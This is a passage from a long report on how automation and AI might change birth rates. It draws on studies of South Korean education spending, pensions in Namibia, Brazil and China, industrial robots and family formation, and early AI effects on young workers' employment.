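If V is $400,000 and there are good jobs for 90% of children, families spend $36,000 per child. If there are good jobs for only 50%, spending rises to $100,000. Every family spends the same amount, so none gains an advantage, but each child costs $64,000 more.

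If only 10% of children can get a good job, spending drops back to $36,000, because most families see little chance of winning. Spending stays high only if the prize also grows. With V at $1.2 million, families would spend $108,000. The contest is therefore most expensive in a partly automated economy, where some excellent jobs survive and the alternatives are poor. When no job is worth competing for, V is zero and parents have no reason to pay for tutoring, unless rank still decides something else they value, such as political office or whom their children marry.

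### The South Korean case

South Korea has a very low birth rate and very high spending on private tuition. About three quarters of schoolchildren take part in after-school programmes, and many teenagers attend private academies called hagwons, sometimes until midnight. Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2023) calculate in *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* that an average family spends 9.2% of its income on each child's education, although most children go to public schools. The returns to private education are low by international standards, which is hard to explain if parents are paying only for skills.

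The poorest fifth of families spend 8.4% of their income per child on private education, compared with 5.1% for the richest fifth. They also had fewer children, with an average of 1.80 compared with 2.03 among two-parent households with mothers born in 1970–75.

Kim and colleagues tested whether families compete by using curfews, imposed by provinces in different years, that made hagwons close at 10 or 11 p.m. Late classes were mostly for richer children, so the curfews had little direct effect on poorer families. Yet when the curfews reduced spending by the richest 15%, poorer families cut back too. A 10% drop in spending by the rich lowered tuition spending in the poorer half by about half a percentage point of the household budget. These families were spending around 6% of their budget on each student, so their tuition bills fell by about 8%, nearly as much in proportion as those of the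 rich.

That estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant when Kim and colleagues allowed for changes common to all provinces in a given year. The curfew study also can't measure any effect on births, because the parents in it already had a child in middle school and had mostly finished having children.

In one model of births, parents compare their children with other people's. They subtract a fraction χ of a benchmark set by other children from their own child's human capital, meaning the skills that determine the child's wage. A fraction of only about 0.08 matches the curfew evidence. Without the comparison, births in the model would be 28% higher, and childlessness in the poorest fifth would fall from 5% to below 1%.

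The 28% figure comes from a model of a generation who had about 1.9 children each. The same percentage increase would raise today's rate of around 0.8 only to about 1.0. Competition over schooling may be an important reason for South Korea's low fertility, but on this estimate most of the gap below replacement has other causes.

A tax of 22% on private education, with a child allowance of about $61 a month, would raise births by 11% in the model and cut education spending by 39%. Later generations would have less human capital and be worse off on average, so the policy favours today's parents over their descendants. If schooling still makes people more productive, ending the competition over education would sacrifice some of that productivity. The loss would be smaller if AI made the skills less useful.

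Kim and colleagues also tried a version in which children compete for a limited number of college places. Education taxes then had little effect on births. This version is closer to a future with few good jobs, and it suggests that governments could find it hard to use taxes to end the competition.

Status concerns would delay a rise in births but might not prevent it. If the parent in the table also compares each child with others (χ = 0.2), the number of children in the first row drops from 1.67 to 1.46. The parent still stops paying for schooling, but only when $1,000 adds less than about 2.7 points, instead of 3.3.

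### Children without a role

People who expect a fully automated future might also decide not to have children at all. Biles (2025) finds it easy to imagine people having fewer children in such a world, because contributing to the common good gives life meaning. He offers no data for this conjecture.

Most of the models above cannot test whether poor prospects for children would lead people to have none, because they assume that parents care about the logarithm of the number of children. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so these parents never choose childlessness, however bleak their children's future. In the South Korean model, parents can get negative satisfaction from having children whose human capital is too low, and those who expect this choose to have none. If AI lowered every child's expected wage far enough, this model would predict widespread childlessness. But Kim and colleagues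 fitted it to a country where about one couple in thirty had no children, which is little basis for predicting how people would behave if no child could expect a wage.

The closest historical evidence concerns economic uncertainty. Hannusch and Yum cite an estimate by Chabé-Ferret and Gobbi that differences in the uncertainty faced by women born in 1910 and in 1933 account for a difference of 0.4 to 0.6 children per woman in completed fertility. Kearney and Levine conclude that births depend more on long-term expectations than on temporary policies. Pessimism about the future could therefore reduce births well before AI changes anyone's wages. But being uncertain about income is different from knowing that a child will be comfortable and have no job. European landowning families raised children who would never need to earn a wage, though they could expect an estate and a place in society.

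## Children as support in old age

A landowner's children could live off the family estate, but in families without one, children have often supported their elderly parents. *Heterogeneous Effects of Income on Physical and Mental Health of the Elderly* reports that in 2000 fewer than 5% of older people in rural China received a pension. About 43% still worked, and 48% depended on their families.

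The old-age security motive is the wish to have children because they will support their parents in old age. It differs from affection, which is a reason to have even a child who will never send money, and from the wish to leave heirs, which concerns what parents give their children. The same couple may have all three motives. People who expect a pension need fewer children for support, but those who want children for their own sake may have more because they no longer have to save so much for retirement.

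### Which way the money flows

In the 1970s the demographer John Caldwell argued that birth rates depend on whether wealth flows from children to parents or from parents to children. Where children produce more than they consume, each child makes the parents richer, so it makes sense to have many. Once parents spend more on their children than they get back, they want fewer children.

Research has given little support to the first half of this claim. *Fertility Theory*, a chapter on Caldwell's work, reports that researchers have not found children to be net providers even where birth rates are high. Caldwell (2005), in *On Net Intergenerational Wealth Flows*, accepted that just before birth rates start to fall, children's farm work may not quite cover what they consume. The balance depends largely on how long they keep working for their parents as adults.

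Children can cost their parents more than they bring in and still be worth having as insurance. Homeowners buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they will receive in claims. Parents may likewise accept a financial loss over thirty years in return for having someone to feed them at 75.

If children are a form of retirement provision, public pensions should reduce births. In *Fertility and Social Security*, Boldrin, De Nardi and Jones (2005) estimated this effect with two models. In the first, parents care about their children's welfare and pass wealth down to them, and larger pensions hardly change the number of births. In the second, children care about their parents and pass wealth up to them, and the growth of public pensions accounts for 55% to 65% of the fertility differences between Europe and the United States and over 80% of the variation across a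 broad range of countries. Better access to ways of saving could account for the half of the fall in rich countries' births over seventy years that pensions do not explain.

These shares are probably too high. Countries with large pension systems also tend to have more educated women, lower infant mortality and bigger cities, and if a model leaves these factors out, its estimate of the effect of pensions can include their effects. Low birth rates may also lead voters to demand pensions, since people with few children have fewer relatives to rely on.

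### A child compared with a savings account

Suppose raising a child costs a farming couple $10,000, about 35 years before they will need help. A grown child who helps gives them $2,000 a year for 15 years, or $30,000. The child has a 95% chance of surviving, a surviving child has a 90% chance of earning enough to help, and a child who can help has an 80% chance of doing so. The expected support is

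$30,000 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = $20,520.

The couple could have saved the $10,000 instead. The table treats the child's support as a single payment after 35 years and measures returns after inflation. The last column shows the $10,000 cost minus what the expected support is worth today.

| Yearly return on savings | What $10,000 grows to | Net cost of a child today |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $10,000 | −$10,500 |
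| 2% | $20,000 | −$300 |
| 5% | $55,200 | $6,300 |

For a couple who can only keep cash at home, having a child is a much better way to provide for old age than saving. If savings earn 2%, the two are about equal. At 5%, saving is much better, but the expected support still covers over a third of the cost of the child, and a couple who also enjoy having children may well pay the rest.

Shen, Zheng and Yang (2020), in *The fertility effects of public pension*, also compare the cost of a child, with interest, to the share of the child's wage that goes to the parents, but in a model without risk. In this model, a pension worth more than its contributions is extra income, and parents spend part of it on children. Shen and colleagues conclude that a pension reduces births when children return more than they cost. But in that case their formula gives a negative number of children even without a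 pension, because parents would want to borrow without limit to have more. A pension can reduce births only if parents face some risk or lack a good way to save.

In a model that the demographer Mead Cain proposed in 1983, parents first work out how many children they need to be reasonably safe from destitution, and have more only if they want them for other reasons. The model assumes that one supportive child is enough. If each child has a chance s of providing support, independently of the others, the chance that none of n children provides it is (1 − s)ⁿ. *The Old-Age Security Motive for Fertility* (Rossi and Godard, 2019) uses this model to show how a pension changes the number of children parents need. The figures below are for parents who accept a risk of destitution of 10% or less.

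| Chance that each child provides support | No pension | 50% chance of a pension | 90% chance of a pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 30% | 7 | 5 | 0 |

A couple who want two children for reasons other than support in old age will have two in the last column and more than two in the others. An unreliable pension helps most where children are also unreliable, and once the pension is nearly certain, improving it further makes no difference.

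Whether longer lives raise or lower births also depends on how people provide for old age. Longer life expectancy reduced births in Wabenga Yango's model because workers saved more. Hannusch and Yum set out a model in which children are the only provision for old age, and there longer life expectancy increases births. If parents place a weight of 0.3 on children and 0.7 on consumption, raising the chance of reaching old age from 50% to 80% increases births by 14.5%, but reduces them by 13.5% if the same parents rely on savings instead.

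### Namibia and Brazil

Before independence in 1990, Namibia paid pensions according to race and ethnic group. Black pensioners could claim 55 to 75 rand a month and white pensioners 382. Many black people in remote areas received nothing. A 1992 law promised the same pension to every resident over 60, and the amounts became equal two years later. In 1996 the government hired a company that drove cash machines to payment points under escort and checked pensioners' fingerprints. The share of eligible people who received the pension rose from about half in 1993–94 to 88% in 1998.

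Rossi and Godard compared black Namibians outside the capital region whose groups had started with poor pensions with those whose groups had started with better ones. In 1992 women had just over six children in the regions with low coverage and just under five in the others. By 2000 the gap had narrowed to 0.3 children, and by 2006 it had closed. Women stopped having children sooner, mostly after 30, rather than starting later, and the number of children they called ideal also fell.

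Raising coverage from about a third to about half, and the benefit from the poverty line to 1.2 times that level, reduced completed fertility by roughly one child. Further increases had no detectable effect, which is consistent with Cain's model.

Independence changed much else in Namibia, but the groups with the worst pensions fell further behind in wealth and urbanisation during these years, which should have kept their birth rates up. A bigger weakness is that individual records of who received a pension in 1993–94 are lost, so Rossi and Godard had to infer each woman's pension prospects from regional coverage and the amounts her ethnic group could claim. This left them with 35 groups to compare.

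Danzer and Zyska (2023), in *Pensions and Fertility*, studied a larger change in Brazil. Until 1991, rural workers needed proof of formal employment to claim a pension. At most 6% of rural women had such proof, and only one person in each household could claim. After the reform, rural women could retire at 55 and men at 60 without having paid contributions, and the benefit doubled from half the minimum wage to the full minimum wage. The present value of the pension that rural workers could expect more than tripled. Little changed for urban workers, who served as the comparison group.

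The yearly chance that a rural woman had a baby fell by about 8%. It fell by 24% among women aged 30 to 44 and did not clearly change among younger women. By 2010 the completed fertility of rural women had dropped by about 1.3 children more than that of urban women. The effect is smaller in the unadjusted averages, where the gap between the two groups narrowed from 2.3 children to 1.3. The long-run estimate is also less certain than the early one because other policies, including the Bolsa Família cash transfers, began in the meantime.

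The details fit the old-age security motive well. Mothers of two became 10% less likely to have a third child in a given year, and mothers of four 29% less likely to have a fifth. But women were no more likely than before to reach 45 without children, so support in old age was a reason for having large families rather than for having children at all.

The reform also helps distinguish the wish for support in old age from the wish for an heir. Women who already had a son became 18% less likely to have another baby, while the change among women who had only daughters was close to zero. Rural land in Brazil usually passes to sons, so women with only daughters still had a reason to want another child even if a pension would support them.

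### China's rural pension

China introduced a rural pension county by county between 2009 and 2012. It paid people over 60 a basic 55 yuan a month, about 28% of the median rural income per person. Guo, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Public pensions and family dynamics*, compared rural and urban residents as the scheme spread and found no effect on the number of births. The one-child policy probably explains this, since it already limited how many children couples could have.

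Married sons also became 5.2 percentage points less likely to live with their parents, a fall of 18%, and 6 points less likely to help them with daily tasks, a fall of 42%. Married daughters, who had traditionally done less of this, showed no significant change. The brideprice that a groom's parents paid fell by roughly 43% (0.554 on a logarithmic scale). Parents who expected a pension had less reason to make sure they had a son, and newborns became 2.8 points more likely to be girls.

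Shen and colleagues did find fewer births when they compared 2,187 married women who joined the scheme between 2010 and 2014 with 1,278 who stayed out. They estimated that joining reduced the number of children by 0.12. But joining was voluntary, and those who joined were older and already had more children, so they may have gone on to have fewer children anyway. Comparing similar women shrinks the estimate to 0.08. The estimate is also larger for richer and better-educated women, even though they should depend least on their children's support. Guo and colleagues' comparison is more convincing, but because of the birth limits, neither study is a good test of how a pension affects births when couples can choose how many children to have.

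### Pensions that help pay for children

A pension can also make children easier to afford. In Namibia, births fell less among women who lived with someone over 60. Rossi and Godard suggest that these households shared the pension, and that the extra income partly offset the reduced need for children's support in old age. Danzer and Zyska estimate that childless women in rural Brazil became about 10% more likely to have a first baby after the pension reform, though some may only have had the baby sooner than they otherwise would have.

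Grandparents who can afford to stop working may also have more time for grandchildren, and the parents may use the hours this saves for paid work. *How Rural Pensions Boosted China's Economy* (Gai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that the rural pension freed younger workers from household duties, and that more of them moved away for better-paid work. The American wives whose husbands began working from home also used the time they gained to earn.

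### When the children cannot earn

In all three countries, young adults could still find work. If automation made that less likely, children would become a worse way to provide for old age. If the chance that the farming couple's child earns enough to help dropped from 90% to 45%, the expected support would fall to $10,260 and, at a 2% return, the child's net cost would rise from zero to about $4,900. Couples who were choosing between savings and children would have fewer children.

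Parents with no savings and no pension might have more children, not fewer, when each child becomes less likely to support them. In Cain's model, when the chance that each child provides support falls from 50% to 30%, the number of children parents need for a decent chance of support rises from four to seven.

Cain's model assumes that each child's bad luck is independent of the others'. An illness or a failed business may affect one brother and spare the rest, but a machine that does farm work more cheaply than people would put all of them out of work together. Suppose parents want to keep their risk of destitution to 10% or less, and each child has a 50% chance of providing support. Adding a 5% chance that none of their children will find work raises the number of children they need from four to five. If that chance is above 10%, no number of children is enough. The old-age security motive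 could therefore raise births while parents see automation as a remote risk, and stop mattering once they take it seriously. No one has yet observed either response.

Automation could also make saving a better alternative to children by raising the return on capital. At 8% a year, $10,000 grows to about $148,000 in 35 years, and the original expected support of $20,520 would cover only 14% of the cost of a child. For a family with $10,000 to invest, this makes children almost irrelevant to retirement. A higher return doesn't help a family with nothing to invest, and if the parents' wages fall, they will find it harder to start saving. The poorest parents could therefore still depend on their children when those children can no longer help.

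Help in old age includes physical care as well as money. In the Chinese study, sons gave less help with daily tasks even though the share of parents who needed it did not change, and 55 yuan a month would not have bought much nursing. Machines that could safely lift and wash people would give those who could afford the machines one less reason to have children. The experts surveyed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues expected less automation of care than of housework, so this may be one of the later changes. Companionship is harder to replace, but wanting a child's company is a reason to have children that doesn't depend on needing support.

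### Paying for pensions without wages

Many public pension systems are pay-as-you-go, in which contributions from today's workers fund today's pensions. In a country with three workers for every two pensioners, a national income of $100,000 per worker and a labour share of 60%, the average wage is $60,000. A contribution of 20% raises $12,000 per worker, enough to pay each pensioner $18,000.

If the labour share fell to 36%, as in the fastest scenario of Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, and national income stayed the same, the average wage would be $36,000 and the same contribution would pay a pension of only $10,800. To keep the pension at $18,000, the government could raise the contribution to 33% of wages, or leave it unchanged and tax capital income at 7.5%.

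If automation doubled national income at the same time, the wage would be $72,000 and the old contribution rate would pay $21,600. Wage-funded pensions shrink only when the labour share falls faster than income grows. Under full automation, wages might be close to zero, and then no contribution rate would raise much. The pensions would be no less affordable, because they would still cost 12% of the original example's national income even if all of that income went to the owners of capital. But the government would have to collect the money from those owners, who may be harder to tax than employees because they can move their wealth abroad.

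Some pensions already depend very little on the wages of the people who receive them. Brazil funds its rural pensions from a tax on agricultural output, a subsidy from urban workers' contributions and the federal treasury. By the end of 2012, China's central government had paid 232 billion of the 262 billion yuan of public money put into the rural pension scheme. Both treasuries get part of their revenue from taxes on work, so this kind of funding protects pensions if wages fall in one sector but not if they fall everywhere.

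Pensions that reduce births also reduce the number of future contributors. Danzer and Zyska put the cost of the Brazilian reform at about 1.7% of GDP in 2011, and attribute 1.3 points of that to children who were not born. The pension system would bear that part of the cost only later, since a child born the year after the reform would have been only 19 in 2011. The calculation also assumes that each of those children would have found a job and paid contributions. In a largely automated economy they might have done neither, so low birth rates would do less damage to pension finances.

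### Why the effect would differ between countries

Where nearly everyone expects a pension they can live on, parents don't need children to avoid destitution, so automation can't reduce that need any further. But support in old age may still be a motive for having children. Danzer and Zyska cite research on two Italian reforms in the 1990s, which found that people whose expected pensions were cut had more children afterwards than people the reforms did not affect. If automation weakened pension systems, births in rich countries might rise a little for the same reason, but only if young people could still earn.

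Rossi and Godard count only eight countries in sub-Saharan Africa with well-developed social pensions. Women there have about three children each, compared with five or six in the rest of the region, though several of the eight are small islands and differ in many other ways. In Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Mozambique, pensions reach less than a quarter of older people. Rossi and Godard predict that paying half of them a pension at or above the poverty line would reduce fertility by about one child per woman. They suggest that introducing a pension where none exists could reduce fertility by as many as two children per woman, from seven to five, but they admit that this is speculative because every group they studied already had some coverage.

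These predictions depend on people believing that the pension will be there. A woman deciding at 30 whether to have a fourth child won't collect a pension for another thirty years. Namibians had seen pensions paid for decades, and Brazil had written its reform into the constitution. A poor country that hoped to fund pensions from the profits of automation would find it harder to convince people that it would pay them, especially if the companies earning those profits were based abroad.

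## What industrial robots did to births

Factories have been buying robots in large numbers since the early 1990s, long enough for researchers to compare births among people in industries that bought many robots with births among people in industries that bought few. In these studies, an industrial robot is a machine that works without a human operator and that a factory can program for several tasks, such as welding, painting or packing.

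A robot that replaces a welder changes his income and the value of his time, and may make him less likely to marry.

### Measuring exposure to robots

Comparing robot counts and birth rates across towns would not reliably show how robots affect births. The International Federation of Robotics, the trade body that collects the figures, reports robots by country and industry, not by town. Firms also choose when to buy robots. A car maker may order them because sales are booming, and the same boom may raise local wages and births.

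Because local figures are lacking, researchers estimate each region's exposure to robots from the industries it had before most robots arrived. They multiply each industry's share of local jobs by the number of robots per thousand workers in that industry nationwide, then add up the results. Suppose car makers across the country install 50 robots per thousand workers and food companies install 2. A town with 20% of its jobs in car making and 5% in food has an exposure of 0.20 × 50 + 0.05 × 2 = 10.1. A town with 2% of its jobs in car making and 20% in food has an exposure of 1.4.

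To deal with the booms, researchers use robot adoption in other countries as an instrument, a variable that predicts local exposure and affects local births only through that exposure. They predict each region's exposure from the robots that the same industries installed abroad, then compare births with that prediction instead of actual exposure. A sales boom at American car makers doesn't change how many robots German car makers buy, so it no longer distorts the comparison.

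This method only compares regions with one another, so it can't detect anything that robots do to a whole country at once, such as making cars cheaper or everyone anxious about their jobs. A region where half the people gain and half lose can also look unaffected. The instrument fails if something else hit the same industries in every country at the same time, because researchers would then attribute that shock's effects to robots.

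### Men's pay and marriage in the United States

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2024), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found no change in overall fertility in the American regions most exposed to robots, but married women there had fewer babies and unmarried women had more. The figures below come from the working paper (Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, 2021), which was released in the month the journal accepted the article, so the published figures may differ slightly. The working paper covers people aged 16 to 50 in 741 local labour markets from 2005 to 2016. The last column gives the effect of 1.9 extra robots per thousand workers, which is one standard deviation of exposure.

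| Outcome | Average | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|---|
| Men's yearly income | $28,320 | −5.8% |
| Women's yearly income | $18,250 | −1.6% (not statistically significant) |
| Share of people divorced | 9.8% | +9% |
| Share of people cohabiting | 3.9% | +10% |
| Yearly births to married women, per 1,000 women | 33 | −12% |
| Yearly births to unmarried women, per 1,000 women | 19 | +15% |

For every 1,000 women, there were about four fewer births to married women and three more to unmarried women, so the changes nearly cancel out. But the finding of no overall change is not very precise, and its margin of error allows for a rise or fall of roughly 7%.

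Robots per thousand workers in the United States as a whole rose from 1.3 to 2.4 during these years, an increase of a little over half a standard deviation. If the estimated effects scale in proportion to that increase, it would have reduced marital births by about 7% and raised nonmarital births by about 9%.

The estimated loss of income for men and women together is 1.7% without the instrument and 4.2% with it. Firms install more robots when business is good, which hides part of the damage to pay. The electronics industry has an outsized influence on the estimates, but leaving it out changes little. Marital births followed no unusual trend between 1980 and 1990 in the places that later got more robots, which makes it less likely that these places were already changing for other reasons.

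Anelli and colleagues explain the results through men's marriage-market value, or how much a man offers as a potential husband. The sociologist William Julius Wilson argued that the loss of factory work made men less attractive as husbands by lowering their earnings. Becker's theory puts more weight on men's earnings relative to women's, since a couple gains less from one partner specialising in paid work when both earn similar amounts. Robots reduced men's pay both in absolute terms and relative to women's, so the results can't show which matters more.

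The averages in the table can illustrate the relative effect. Suppose couples pool their incomes and share them equally. A woman on $18,250 who marries a man on $28,320 has $23,285 to spend, a gain of $5,035. After the changes in pay, she would gain only $4,360. A fall of 5.8% in men's pay has therefore reduced her financial gain from marriage by 13%. (This ignores what couples save by sharing a home.)

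Some of the shift from marital to nonmarital births may come from couples having the same babies without marrying first. Anelli and colleagues found similar changes when they calculated birth rates separately for married and unmarried women, but those results don't rule this out. If couples about to have children stop marrying first, the birth rate falls among married women and rises among unmarried women, even if nobody changes their plans for children.

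Anelli and colleagues' estimates of completed fertility have a related problem. Among women aged 45 and over, greater exposure to robots was associated with 3.7% fewer children for married women and 21% more for unmarried women. But robots also increased divorce, and when a mother of three divorces, her children count toward the average for unmarried women instead of the average for married women. The survey has no marital histories, so the researchers advise caution about these figures.

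### Imports, coal and gas

Foreign competition has also changed what men without degrees can earn. According to Anelli and colleagues' summary, research by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that when competition from foreign manufacturers reduced American men's earnings, both marriage and fertility fell. The robot study found no such fall in overall fertility. One possible reason is that employment rose in the areas with more robots, which Anelli and colleagues link to new, lower-paid service jobs. A warehouse job may pay less than one at a car plant, but the income still helps cover the cost of a child.

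Booms in jobs for men show what happens when their prospects improve. In the 1970s, high coal prices created well-paid work for men in Appalachia. The economist Dan Black and his colleagues found that marriage and marital births rose while nonmarital births fell, the reverse of what robots did. Kearney and Wilson later studied the fracking boom, which also raised the pay of men without much education. Births rose again, but marriage did not. Anelli and colleagues suggest that social norms had changed in the meantime, so that couples with more money no longer saw marriage as the next step.

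These studies agree that births tend to follow men's earnings, while the effect on marriage depends on the period. Adserà notes that after earlier losses of male jobs, a rise in teenage births in some disadvantaged groups partly offset the decline in births among other women. Teenage births have since dropped sharply, so a rise in births outside marriage may be less likely to make up for a fall within marriage in future.

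### Earlier births in some European regions, later in others

Robots could also change when people have children. Costanzo (2025), in *Robots, jobs, and optimal fertility timing*, studied women's average age at first birth in 59 regions of seven European countries between 2000 and 2021. Countries with older populations tend to automate more, so low birth rates might cause robot adoption rather than result from it. To address this, Costanzo used robot adoption in three countries outside the sample, Denmark, France and Italy, as an instrumental variable.

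Robots had no detectable effect on the average age at first birth, which was 30.5, but the effect differed with women's education. In regions with an above-average share of women who had not finished upper secondary school, one more robot per thousand workers brought first births forward by about four months compared with other regions. In regions with many graduates, it brought them forward by nearly three months. In regions where an above-average share of women had finished school but not gone on to university, it delayed them by nearly three months.

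Costanzo's explanation is that robots mainly replace people in routine jobs that need a moderate amount of training, while demand holds up for both professionals and workers in less skilled services. People in the middle may put off having children because they are unsure of keeping their jobs, and also because they expect their time to be worth less later. A woman who expects her pay to fall has a reason to work now and have a baby later, when she would lose less pay by staying at home. In Costanzo's simulations, uncertainty made very little difference, and changes in the value of people's time produced results closer to the data. But the simulations took people's expectations about technology from a 1997 survey, so they are better evidence that this explanation could work than that it is correct.

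The result for the least educated regions is the weakest. When Costanzo used the exact share of women at each level of education together with the instrument, the effect there disappeared.

In the regions where first births came earlier, birth rates rose among women in their early twenties and fell among women in their early thirties, leaving total fertility about the same.

Other research on births in European regions found that robots reduced fertility in industrial, low-skilled or technologically lagging regions, and that fertility rose in prosperous regions with highly skilled populations, according to *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden* (Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy, 2026). Costanzo describes the reductions as slight.

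### What happened to Swedish workers

When a region has more graduates and fewer births, the graduates may not be the ones having fewer children. To see whose behaviour changed, Matysiak and colleagues used Swedish population registers from 1994 to 2017, with the work and family histories of about 6.2 million people who began the study without children. They measured each worker's exposure to robots by the growth in robots per worker in that person's industry since 1993, after subtracting the part due to the industry's own growth.

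On average, the effects were small. A one standard deviation higher robot exposure was associated with a 4% lower rate of first births among childless men and a 1% lower rate among women. Most other differences were similar in size or smaller, but the results varied with education.

| Education | First birth, men | First birth, women | Divorce, men | Divorce, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper secondary school or less | −6% | +1% | +6% | +5% |
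| Further study below a degree | −1% | −3% | −5% | +3% |
| University degree | +5% | +3% | −12% | −14% |

Graduates in industries with more robots started families sooner and stayed married more often. Men with the least education became less likely to have a first child and more likely to divorce. Automation can raise demand for graduates who program robots or manage production, and reduce it for assembly workers.

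The Swedish and regional results seem to conflict, since Costanzo found that robots brought births forward in the least educated regions. Part of the difference is that the studies group education levels differently. A Swede who left education after upper secondary school is in the lowest group of the table, but Costanzo would put the same person in the medium group, where robots delayed births. The Swedish comparison also follows people who work alongside robots, whereas the regional one includes people who don't, such as cleaners and waiters.

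Matysiak and colleagues repeated the analysis using robot adoption in Finland as the instrument, and got similar but less precise results. The estimated fall in first births among the least educated men increased from 6% to 9%, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The differences in divorce are much better established. With the instrument, the estimated reduction among graduates was 17% to 18%, with a margin of error of about six points.

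Larger effects appear among jobless people who had left an industry with many robots. One standard deviation more robots in their former industry went with a 10% lower rate of first births for women and a 9% lower rate for men. The instrumental-variable estimates were 12% and 17%. These people were a small part of the population, because most workers who lost jobs to robots found other jobs, often worse ones.

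Whether people had a job made far more difference than how many robots their industry used. Childless men with jobs became fathers at twice the rate of those without, and childless women with jobs became mothers at a 76% higher rate than those without. These comparisons allow for age and education, but poor health, for example, could keep someone from working and also from having children. Among fathers of two, however, those with jobs were about a fifth less likely to have a third child than those without.

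The figures for first births are evidence against the idea that people will have more children if they lose their jobs but keep an income. Sweden pays generous unemployment benefits, yet people without work still put off having a first child. But they may be waiting until they find a job. The Swedish evidence is therefore a poor guide to what people would do in a fully automated economy once they knew there was no job to wait for.

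German evidence also suggests a growing divide between workers. In *Structural labour market change, cognitive work, and entry to parenthood in Germany*, Bogusz, Matysiak and Kreyenfeld linked how much thinking different occupations require to people's life histories from 1984 to 2018. Men and women in the least cognitive jobs became increasingly less likely to have a first child than those in the most cognitive ones. They were also more likely to remain childless, so they were not just having children later. The study measures the content of jobs, not the spread of machines, and globalisation could have produced the same divide.

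Robots account for very little of the fall in Swedish fertility, from 1.98 children per woman in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024. Matysiak and colleagues consider their contribution negligible because the effects are small, mostly concern people in manufacturing, and partly cancel out. For example, if 45% of exposed workers have 6% fewer children and the other 55% have 5% more, the total number of children hardly changes.

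### Would AI have the same effects?

That balance depends on enough people gaining. Graduates gained from robots, but AI can do much of the work that graduates do. If the 55% in the example also had 6% fewer children, births among exposed workers would fall by 6%. Even a 6% fall across the whole population would only take the American fertility rate from 1.6 to 1.5. But losing a job could have a larger effect than working in an industry that uses more machines.

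Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find that American women are also more exposed to AI than men on average. Exposure doesn't always mean replacement, and Adserà cites an IMF report forecasting that women will face greater risks from AI but also have more to gain, because many work in jobs where it could assist them.

Employment in AI-exposed occupations has so far grown more slowly for women than for men. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) compares 2017–19 with January 2023 to June 2026. In occupations with a high exposure score of 3.5, men's employment grew by an estimated 17.8% and women's by 0.5%. In occupations with a score of zero, men's employment fell by 4.9% and women's hardly changed. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of the gap. The comparison spans the pandemic, so AI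 may not be the cause.

The argument about marriage would reverse if AI reduced women's pay more than men's. If women's average income fell by 5.8% and men's by 1.6% (the American losses from robots with the sexes swapped), a woman's financial gain from marrying would rise by 6%, from $5,035 to about $5,340, but the couple's joint income would fall by 3%. More people might marry but have less money to raise children.

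The economist Jessamyn Schaller, whom Anelli and colleagues cite, found that better job prospects for men raise fertility and better prospects for women reduce it by less. On that evidence, births might rise slightly if AI took only women's jobs. The Swedish figures make this doubtful, at least for first births, because childless women with jobs were much more likely to become mothers than those without. Where couples need two incomes before they feel ready for a child, losing either could delay them.

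### Young workers and the first signs of an effect

The clearest sign of AI's effect on employment is among people who have just started work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap.

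Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Total employment in this age group fell by only 2% because other occupations were growing.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. Some of the exposed occupations were already following different trends before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18% relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9% after adjusting for the share of each occupation's workers who have a degree. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI affects them because their jobs rely on the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

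Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in occupations more exposed to AI. This can be reconciled with the payroll study, because employers can hire fewer 23-year-olds without laying anyone off, and the slowdown may be too small to notice among workers of all ages. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, also found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and concluded that AI had raised overall unemployment only slightly.

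Workers are more worried than these figures suggest. In the survey by Hartley and colleagues, Americans put the chance of losing their job to AI within two years at 20% on average, and those who used AI at work put it at 25%. People who expect to lose their jobs may postpone having children even if the layoffs never come. Costanzo's simulations imply that this would have little effect, but the estimates for women born in 1910 and 1933 suggest that uncertainty can have a large effect.

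Matysiak and colleagues expect AI to cause substantial further delays in family formation, because a poor start at work affects when people settle down. In 2026 it is too early to check this against birth rates. If the workers in the payroll study have their first child at around 30, as women did in Costanzo's regions, most of those births would come in the early 2030s.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct estimate of how exposure to AI has changed births. The data for one exist. Davis and colleagues compared births across occupations and states to measure the effect of home working, and a researcher could do the same for AI exposure. But many of the jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. An accountant may have a second child because she no longer commutes, while a younger colleague delays the first because the firm has stopped hiring juniors. A comparison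 that ignored home working could find no effect of AI even if AI had reduced births.

Such comparisons also need occupations or regions that the technology has barely touched. Researchers studying industrial robots could compare car-making towns with places that had few factories. If AI spread through nearly every kind of work at once, they would have no such places to use for comparison, so the largest effects on births would be the hardest to measure.

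## Income that does not come from work

Robots and AI have so far changed people's wages without removing their need to work for a living. Under full automation, households would have no wages, and any income would come from investments, property or the state. Researchers have studied how births respond to layoffs, pay rises and windfalls, each of which resembles part of that situation.

A layoff takes away income and frees up time. It also leaves people unsure what they will earn next, and most expect to look for another job. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that births fell more when women lost their jobs than when men did, even though men's job losses reduced family income more. Lost income therefore can't fully explain the fall in births.

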